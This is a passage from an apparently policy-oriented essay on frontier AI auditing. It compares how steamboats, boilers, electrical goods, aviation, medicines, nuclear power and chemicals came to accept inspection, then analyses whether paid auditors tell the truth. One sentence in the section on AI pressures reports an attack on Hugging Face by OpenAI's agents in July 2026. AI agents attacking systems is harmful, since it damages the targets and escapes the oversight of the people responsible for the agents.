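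Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of both laws from records of explosions and traffic on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. In simplified form, their main model was

$$\ln(\text{explosions per million person-miles}) = a + b\,t + c\,X - 1.049\,D$$

where $t$ is the year, $X$ stands for the age and crowding of the boats, and $D$ is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. Since $e^{-1.049}$ is about 0.35, explosions were some 65 percent less frequent after the second law than the earlier trend would have predicted. The same test found no effect from the 1838 law.

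However, the opponents of regulation were partly right. By the same records, explosions per mile travelled had already fallen by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and around 1850, without effective inspection. Builders had improved their boilers, and many boats had gained a separate pump that kept working at the dock. Some of the drop after 1852 may also have come from equipment that was spreading anyway, and the study covers only eight years under the second law. In 1865, over a decade after the inspection service began, the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis and killed more than 1,500 people.

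Like the 1838 Act, the Illinois audit law makes the company pay the inspector and sets no safety threshold. It is weaker in one respect, because an AI developer chooses its own auditor, whereas a judge chose the steamboat inspector.

### Factory boilers

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land, of which the United States had about 100,000 by 1890. Attempts to pass state inspection laws kept failing. A period article republished by Maritime History of the Great Lakes explains that legislators feared hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers, used on farms and at oil wells. These boilers most needed inspection. The writer found reports of 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the towns used far more steam power.

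Insurers started inspecting boilers long before most states did. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, English factory owners formed an association in Manchester to inspect members' boilers, and in 1859 another company began combining inspection with insurance. Americans copied the idea in 1866 with the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its founders saw insurance mainly as a way to get owners to accept inspection, according to a history published by Munich Re, which now owns the company.

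Hartford insured a boiler only after an inspector had examined it inside and out and the owner had repaired any serious faults. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's results for February 1869, when inspectors examined 332 boilers, condemned four, and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and the hammer went through. The company said it often found such faults in places that already had compulsory inspections, because official inspectors used only a pressure test, which missed internal corrosion. Hartford was selling a rival service, but its criticism was specific and plausible.

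Hartford also had a financial reason to be thorough, because it had to pay if a boiler it had approved blew up. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from around 1916, gives the early prices. A factory with two boilers might have paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. Suppose Hartford spent half the premium on inspection, as was normal by Fitch's time. The inspection saved the company money if it reduced the yearly chance of a total loss, $p$, by more than half a percentage point:

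$$\Delta p \times \$4{,}000 > \$20 \;\Longrightarrow\; \Delta p > 0.5\%$$

This incentive protected property better than people, since the first policies did not cover deaths and injuries. Insurance was also voluntary. Fitch reports that sawmills, which maintained their boilers badly, had far more explosions than power companies, and that most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance.

A disaster finally led to compulsory rules for boilers on land. In March 1905, a boiler explosion and fire at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its standards in 1908 (ASME, *140 Years and Counting*), and Ohio wrote its own law in 1911.

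Boiler makers now had to satisfy several states' rules, and some makers began to want a common standard. In 1911 the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. Two manufacturers sat on the committee that wrote it, alongside professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. Other companies fought the project. Some makers objected to limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules. A Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his business, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

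ASME published its boiler code in 1915, but a state could still require its own inspection and stamp. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an industry representative who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. State inspectors formed a National Board in 1919 so that one inspection would satisfy all its members, and most states eventually wrote the ASME code into law. The code probably saved many lives, though stronger welded drums and X-ray examination also made boilers safer from the 1930s.

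The boiler makers got something close to a national rule without a federal law displacing the states' laws. AI developers could get much of what they want the same way if states adopted a common audit standard and accepted one another's reports. This approach would be slower than an act of Congress, and a single large state could refuse to join.

### Electrical goods

Fires destroyed large parts of American cities in the late nineteenth century, and electric wiring became a new cause of them. City governments tried to impose stricter building rules. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how developers and ordinary citizens resisted these rules to keep building costs down, while officials lacked the money and expertise to check every building. Fire insurers paid for the damage, so they had a strong interest in finding out which products were safe.

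William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year he founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) with money from fire insurers' associations. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* puts the cost of the first equipment at $350. Manufacturers did not have to submit anything to UL, but insurers could refuse to cover a building that used unapproved materials, and cities began to write UL standards into their building codes. Manufacturers could also advertise UL's approval.

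UL added its famous label in 1906. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the idea partly to a theatre fire that killed about 600 people in 1903, after which Merrill saw how easily companies could sell fire equipment that didn't work. Merrill explained the system in a 1914 speech reprinted by Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*:

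1. Engineers tested a sample of the product in the laboratory.
2. A council of 22 outside experts, including a federal official, reviewed the results.
3. UL inspectors visited the factory, compared its output with the approved sample, and attached labels to the goods that matched.
4. For some industries, UL also collected products after months or years of use and tested them again.

Inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories by then, and manufacturers had used 40 million labels the year before. Merrill called it a fallacy to judge a product from one test of a sample, because the factory might later make something worse. A single evaluation of an AI model before launch has a similar limitation, because companies change their models and safeguards after release.

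Merrill thought labels helped manufacturers too. Without them, a careful company could lose sales to a cheaper competitor whose product looked the same, and might eventually have to cut quality as well. UL became financially independent of the insurers in 1916 and relied on manufacturers' fees, but it charged the same amount whether a product passed or failed.

The number of fires UL prevented is hard to estimate because there is no comparable country without it. Much of the early praise also came from UL itself. Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923) gives a glowing account, but UL held the copyright. Lytton, a law professor, is more independent but chose UL as an example of certification that worked, not as a typical certifier.

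Between 1968 and 1970, UL and trade associations defended self-regulation before a national commission on product safety, which concluded that it was inadequate. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), by the political scientist Ross Cheit, compares private and public standards for products such as woodstoves and gas heaters. Brown University's summary of the book says some of the private standards were surprisingly strict, but government was better placed to study real-world accidents.

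### Aviation

In the early 1920s, anyone in America could buy a war-surplus aeroplane and sell rides in it, and federal law required neither a pilot's licence nor an inspection. According to figures from 1924, itinerant commercial pilots had one death for about every 13,500 miles flown, compared with one for about every 463,000 in the Post Office's airmail service, which examined its pilots and inspected its planes.

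Aircraft manufacturers readily accepted federal regulation. Nick Komons, a historian at the Federal Aviation Administration, describes in *Bonfires to Beacons* (1978) how the industry lobbied for it while Congress argued for years. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, remarked that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. The resistance came mostly from itinerant pilots, who could not easily afford new aircraft, and from politicians who doubted that Congress had power over flights within a single state.

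The aircraft companies had good commercial reasons to accept inspection. Frightened people would not buy tickets, and banks and insurers were reluctant to support an industry with so many crashes. Several states had started to write their own rules, which was impractical for planes that could cross state lines within an hour. The manufacturers also faced competition from thousands of cheap surplus planes, many of which would fail an airworthiness inspection. Safety rules would therefore eliminate some of their rivals as well as make flying safer, which fits Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers.

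Insurers had tried a voluntary scheme first, and Brearley's book shows that UL was certifying aircraft and pilots by 1923. Federal law did not require a certificate to fly until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required one for interstate commerce. Under the act, the Department of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes. It also took over the lighted beacons that guided pilots at night, so the industry received expensive public infrastructure as well as regulation.

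Airline travel became much safer over the next decade, though better engines, radios and weather forecasts also helped. The inspectors' lack of independence soon became a problem, because the department ran the navigation aids and also investigated crashes that faulty aids might have caused. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, a Senate committee attacked the department's record, and in 1938 Congress gave accident investigations to a separate board.

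Aviation is the best precedent for AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for regulation. The comparison is imperfect because travelers who fear a plane crash can take the train, whereas people can't protect themselves from an AI-designed pathogen by not using AI.

### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. Franklin Roosevelt's administration proposed a stronger law in 1933. Makers of patent medicines said it would destroy people's right to treat themselves, and newspapers that depended on their advertising often sided with them. *Food and Drug Legislation in the New Deal* (1970), Charles Jackson's history of the law, describes how the bill was delayed and weakened over five years.

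In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the syrup's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling the product as a "solution" would have broken no federal law. Federal officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

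The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act passed the following June and introduced a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The agency reviewed tests that the companies ran themselves. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period, to as many as 180 days. OpenAI's blueprint would put a similar deadline on government tests of AI models.

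The weakness of that arrangement became obvious in the 1960s. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor. The agency had to act before each deadline, so Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. A less stubborn reviewer might have let a deadline pass. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the drug eventually harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide.

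Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. Drug makers fought his patent proposals especially hard, and the American Medical Association argued that doctors, not officials, should decide whether a drug worked. His bill was close to failure when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed it unanimously that October, without the patent provisions. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

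The agency then reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. It judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, which suggests that the market had not been good at removing them. Economists still argue about how much the 1962 law slowed the arrival of useful new drugs.

Disaster mattered more here than in any of the other industries, but both laws grew out of existing bills. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) also stresses how skilfully FDA officials used each scandal to strengthen the agency. A disaster may help only if someone has a workable proposal ready, and the proposal that passes may have been written for a different problem.

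### Nuclear power

Nuclear power plants already needed a federal licence when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened the public and wrecked an expensive plant. Before then, most electricity companies thought that meeting the regulations was enough, and each ran its reactors largely as it liked. They shared little information about near misses, including one at an Ohio plant in 1977 that closely resembled the start of the accident.

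The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on extensive interviews, explains that they did so because executives believed another serious accident anywhere in the country could close every reactor. A well-run company therefore had a direct interest in how badly run ones behaved, and could protect itself only by helping to inspect them.

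INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant, roughly every two years. They watch operators at work, compare what they see with the best practice in the industry, and give the plant a confidential grade. Rees describes four sources of pressure on a company with a bad one:

- Once a year INPO gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them how the plants ranked.
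- INPO could write to a company's directors if its managers ignored the problem.
- The industry's own insurer required INPO membership and took the grades into account in its premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could fine a company or shut down its plant.

Rees thinks the last of these was essential. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its plan for reopening the plant was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. The company took its private inspectors seriously only after a public regulator had closed the plant.

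American reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and changes in the electricity market gave owners more reason to avoid shutdowns. The system can still fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented.

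American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor win customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they have more to lose from letting one another's engineers inspect their operations. INPO's reports are secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release them. Secrecy may make plant workers more candid, but the public has to trust that the system works.

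### Chemicals

Chemical companies tried something similar with much less success. In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next year a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. The industry had long resisted detailed regulation of its plants and now faced the prospect of much more. Its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, three years after the Canadian association started one.

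Every member had to promise to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. At first no outsider had to check the reports, and the association did not expel companies for performing badly.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its industry and size. Between 1987 and 1996, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to benefit from the programme's reputation but did little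 to improve.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. In one 2013 study, they found that members' plants had about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than they would have had outside the programme. In another, they found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own factory, whereas most of the harm from air pollution falls on other people. If so, self-regulation worked best where companies already had a reason to be careful.

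Responsible Care began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, well after the period these studies cover. The studies would have been impossible without the register, which Congress made compulsory in 1986 after Bhopal. AI has no equivalent register, so nobody could run the same test on the companies that signed the White House accord.

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a frightening accident in an industry whose companies shared a reputation. The nuclear companies also had inspectors from outside the plant, an insurer that cared about the results, and a regulator that could shut them down. The chemical companies' programme had none of these in its first decade.

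### Which pressures exist for AI

| Pressure | Where it mattered most | For frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Steamboats, factory boilers, medicines, nuclear power, chemicals | Partly present: serious incidents, but no mass deaths |
| Insurers | Factory boilers, electrical goods, nuclear power | Weak |
| Liability | Nuclear power; it largely failed for steamboats | Uncertain |
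| Customers' fear | Aviation, electrical goods | Weak for catastrophic risks |
| Shared reputation | Nuclear power, chemicals | Partly present |
| Wish for one national rule | Factory boilers, aviation | Strong |

Three Mile Island shows that an accident can change an industry without killing anyone. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have had a similar effect, since six companies signed the White House accord about ten weeks later. But laws written after an accident tend to address that accident. The 1938 drug law, for example, required proof that a medicine was safe but not that it worked. Rules that respond to the recent AI incidents may likewise focus on hacking and do less about biological weapons.

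The absence of insurers is probably the biggest difference between AI and the boiler and electrical industries. Hartford could learn from thousands of explosions which defects were dangerous, and no single explosion was likely to bankrupt it. Insurers have no claims history for AI catastrophes, and the losses could be larger than any insurer could pay. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose many contributors include people from UL's commercial arm and an AI insurance company, urges governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. If the wording of ordinary policies stays unclear, developers can assume they are covered while insurers hope they won't have to pay. Even an exclusion might help, because a developer that knew it had no cover might buy a special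 policy and accept an inspection to get it.

When private insurance is too small to cover an industry's accidents, a government can make the companies share the cost, as the United States did with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy as much insurance as the market offers. Since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a common fund if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that insurance covers. Each company therefore has money at stake in the others' safety, although the Act weakens this incentive by limiting the industry's total liability. Congress could impose the same requirements on AI developers, but five companies would make a much smaller fund than dozens of electricity companies.

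Lawsuits alone have a poor record of improving safety. The 1838 steamboat law gave victims an unusually favourable rule of evidence, but it achieved almost nothing. Large AI developers at least have enough money to make suing them over ordinary harms worthwhile.

A serious accident at one frontier AI developer could hurt the others by leading to stricter rules, but they might also gain its customers, which could not happen among electricity companies with local monopolies. If Anthropic thinks OpenAI is behaving dangerously, it has no industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) through which to inspect OpenAI.

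The wish for one national rule is the strongest of the six pressures on AI developers, but a lenient rule would satisfy it as well as a strict one. Boiler makers and aircraft manufacturers wanted a common standard and accepted a demanding one, whereas Andreessen Horowitz would prefer a common standard without audits. The wish for uniformity still gives legislators something to bargain with.

Where inspection worked, a company that refused it lost something valuable. A steamboat lost its licence, a factory lost its boiler insurance, and a drug maker could not sell the drug. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care's codes lost very little. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments apply similar pressure by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy. This would not need a general licensing law, but it might not be enough for the largest developers if government contracts were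 only a small part of their business.

### What six examples leave out

All six industries eventually accepted some kind of inspection, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 30 industries had serious disasters and only these six went on to accept inspection. Someone who studied the six would find a disaster before every reform, and might conclude that disasters reliably produce reform. The true rate would be

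$$P(\text{inspection} \mid \text{disaster}) = \frac{6}{30} = 20\%$$

Some industries have escaped inspection for decades. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009. Makers of dietary supplements persuaded Congress in 1994 to let them keep selling their products without the FDA's approval. The law that created the Consumer Product Safety Commission excluded guns. All three industries had customers who liked the product and would defend it, as AI companies do.

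The successful cases were also slow. Thirty-six years passed between the first deadly steamboat explosion and a law that measurably reduced such explosions, and nearly fifty between Hartford's first boiler policies and the ASME code. During those decades engineers learned from hundreds of accidents, each of which could kill only people nearby.

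## Whether inspectors paid by the inspected company tell the truth

Getting an industry to accept inspection achieves little if the inspectors pass companies that should fail. Under the 1838 steamboat law, inspectors lived on fees from boat owners, and many barely looked at the boilers. Companies still choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets, and the Illinois law extends this model to AI.

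The public wants the inspector to report the truth, while the company usually wants a pass, and only the company can hire a different inspector. But inspectors also have a selfish reason to be honest, because a certificate is worth buying only if people believe it, and an inspector caught lying may lose every client. Whether an inspector tells the truth depends largely on how much money is at stake and how likely the inspector is to get caught.

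### When honesty pays

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models a certifier who can either inspect honestly or take a bribe to pass a bad product. Buyers discover the truth once they have used the product, and they never again trust a certifier who lied. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future profits. Strausz assumes that every lie comes to light. If a lie comes to light only with probability $q$, the certifier stays honest as long as

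$$b \le q \cdot \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the gain from a false pass, $\pi$ is the certifier's yearly profit, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next year. Suppose a certifier makes a $2 million profit each year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. Its future profits are worth $18 million today. If it has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, it expects to lose $3.6 million by lying. It would therefore turn down $3 million for a false pass but accept $4 million.

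The discount factor also reflects how long the auditor expects to stay in business. A young firm that might run out of money next year could have a $\delta$ of 0.5, and its limit would fall to $400,000.

Fierce competition on price can make auditors less honest, because it leaves them with no profits to lose if they are caught lying. Strausz finds that honest certification sometimes requires fees higher than a monopolist would normally charge, which is a problem for legislators who want audits to be cheap. The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that buyers eventually learn the truth. Stolper, another economist, points to a growing number of models in which certifiers issue inflated certificates.

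### Auditors with only a few clients

Few auditors take cash bribes. A client's usual means of persuasion is its own business. Suppose a client provides a share $s$ of an auditor's profit and will leave if it fails the audit. The gain from a false pass is then the future profit from that client, and the auditor stays honest if

$$\frac{\delta s\pi}{1-\delta} \le q\cdot\frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta} \;\Longrightarrow\; s \le q$$

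To make lying unprofitable for an auditor, the chance of exposure must be at least as large as the client's share of the auditor's profit. That is 1 percent for an auditor with 100 equal clients, 20 percent for one with five, and 50 percent for one with two. In the example above, an auditor with four equal clients would make $500,000 a year from each. Keeping one of them would be worth $4.5 million, more than the $3.6 million it would expect to lose by lying.

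There are only about five frontier developers. If they divided their business among two or three specialist auditors, each auditor would have one to three clients, and even a fairly high chance of exposure might not keep that auditor honest. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would have more to lose, if a scandal over an AI audit would drive those clients away too.

If a single auditor served all five developers, a developer that failed could not threaten to switch to another. Strausz also finds that honest certification tends towards monopoly, because a reputation is worth more to a certifier with more future work. But a private monopoly could overcharge its clients and would have little reason to improve its methods.

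Auditors may also be unlikely to be caught when they get the most important judgements wrong. If an auditor wrongly passes a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 99 times out of 100 no catastrophe will reveal the mistake. It is easier to catch an auditor who falsely says that a company ran its promised tests, because employees know what happened and there should be records. Compliance audits like the one in Illinois are therefore easier to keep honest than broad judgements about safety.

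### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make paid auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors, who take readings three times a year and report them to the state's pollution board. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement.

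Gujarat's rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their approval every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the board considered the audits useless for enforcement. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

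The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

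The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat the readings at a sample of these plants too.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without raising suspicion.

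The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of the plants.

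The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The researchers also have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

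Some of this would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms to assign, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. Two competent people might reasonably disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's pollution control board also wanted to know whether the auditors were telling the truth. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how closely the board was involved from the start. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random across the state.

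### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard and Poor's followed in July 1974. The four-year gap lets researchers separate the effect of the change from other changes in the bond market at the time.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one of the two charging borrowers. After Standard and Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. The higher rating saved the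 borrower about $51,000 a year in interest, at 1974 prices.

A more generous rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after rating agencies started charging borrowers, their default predictions improved relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This may be because borrowers share more private information with agencies they hire. AI developers might also give more access to auditors they choose, although a law can require them to give access to any auditor.

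More recent evidence is less favourable to the agencies. Some loans carry an interest rate that rises when the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade costs the agency's own client money, $520,000 a year in the median case. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were slower to downgrade these borrowers when the cost was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost cut the chance of a downgrade in any three-month period by about 25%. Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade the clients likely to bring them the most profit, which fits the argument about auditors with a few large clients.

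The two largest credit rating agencies settled with the US government over inflated ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this changed the agencies' behaviour in the loan market. They also found that banks charged borrowers extra interest to allow for the bias, while less informed investors who bought the loans later mostly did not allow for it. Readers of published AI audit summaries would probably resemble those later investors, since they would know little about the auditor's relationship with the developer.

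### Inspectors whom the company does not choose

Government inspectors have no client to lose. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012) describes a study by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson that compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

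The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own logs because inspectors often make an employer keep better records, and a more complete log can make a workplace look more dangerous than before. Counts of AI incidents could mislead people in the same way once audits begin.

In the study, the agency randomly chose which employers to inspect, but the researchers didn't have the list it had chosen from and had to find matching employers themselves. The study is therefore not quite the randomised trial its title suggests, which is why the U.S. Department of Labor's review of it, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its evidence as moderate.

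The same researchers later studied federal inspections, this time with a truly random lottery among 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by only about 3 percent, a result just short of statistical significance. Public inspection probably makes workplaces safer, but perhaps by less than the California study suggested. Both studies compare public inspection with little or no inspection, not with inspection by private inspectors paid by the employer, so they don't show which kind of inspector is more truthful.

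### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Inspection failed in a different way in each of the four cases below. These cases are notorious, so they can't show how often paid inspectors lie, and Strausz notes that documented cases are fairly rare.

Enron, an American energy company, hid its debts in partnerships that it controlled, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, about half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. The total was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By the formula above, Andersen should have stayed honest even with only a small chance of getting caught.

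The partner in charge of the audit, however, depended on Enron for most of his work. In early 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed an internal expert from the account. The expert had objected to Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained. The people who gained by pleasing Enron would bear only a small part of the loss if Andersen's reputation collapsed. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen lost most of its clients within months.

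The bias may have been unintentional. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that auditors who work closely with a client come to see ambiguous evidence the client's way, even when they try to be fair. If so, fines and threats will work less well than the formula implies, because people can't be deterred from a bias they don't know they have.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for auditors of companies listed on American stock markets:

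- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a sample of their work and fines them.
- Independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hire the auditor.
- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.

The audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not. Strausz suggests that the consulting ban could make auditors easier to corrupt, because it reduces the profits they would lose if caught. But a client can threaten to take its consulting work away from an honest auditor, so the ban also reduces the temptation to be dishonest.

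The board's inspections seem to have helped. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. In a 2016 paper, he found that those who faced inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But the board still found serious gaps in the evidence behind 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, although it tends to pick the riskier ones.

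Inspection also works less well if the auditor knows where the inspectors will look. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and some staff reworked the files for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises Boeing engineers to approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

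The 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Late in development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing it did not learn of the change. Boeing also had a commercial reason to downplay the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

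In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised engineers who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. That pressure might have kept them quiet, but the bigger failure was probably that nobody outside Boeing had all the information. A reform law in December 2020 let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but it made the agency approve the engineers individually, banned managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

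A frontier developer's internal safety team, on which the White House accord partly relies, is in much the same position as those engineers.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body, the kind of organisation that will also certify some high-risk AI systems in Europe. About 300,000 or more women received PIP implants before French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

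TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. Its inspectors did not test the implants or look at the company's business records. Comparing purchases with sales would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it made.

There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud. Its inspectors may have been honest, but they looked only at what PIP chose to show them. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test products, unless they had reason to suspect a problem. French courts have nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU's newer medical-device rules, which began to apply in 2021, require notified bodies to make a surprise inspection at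 least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI company could similarly deceive an auditor by presenting carefully selected test results, especially if it can control how the auditor reads its documents, as Illinois allows.

### The Brumadinho dam

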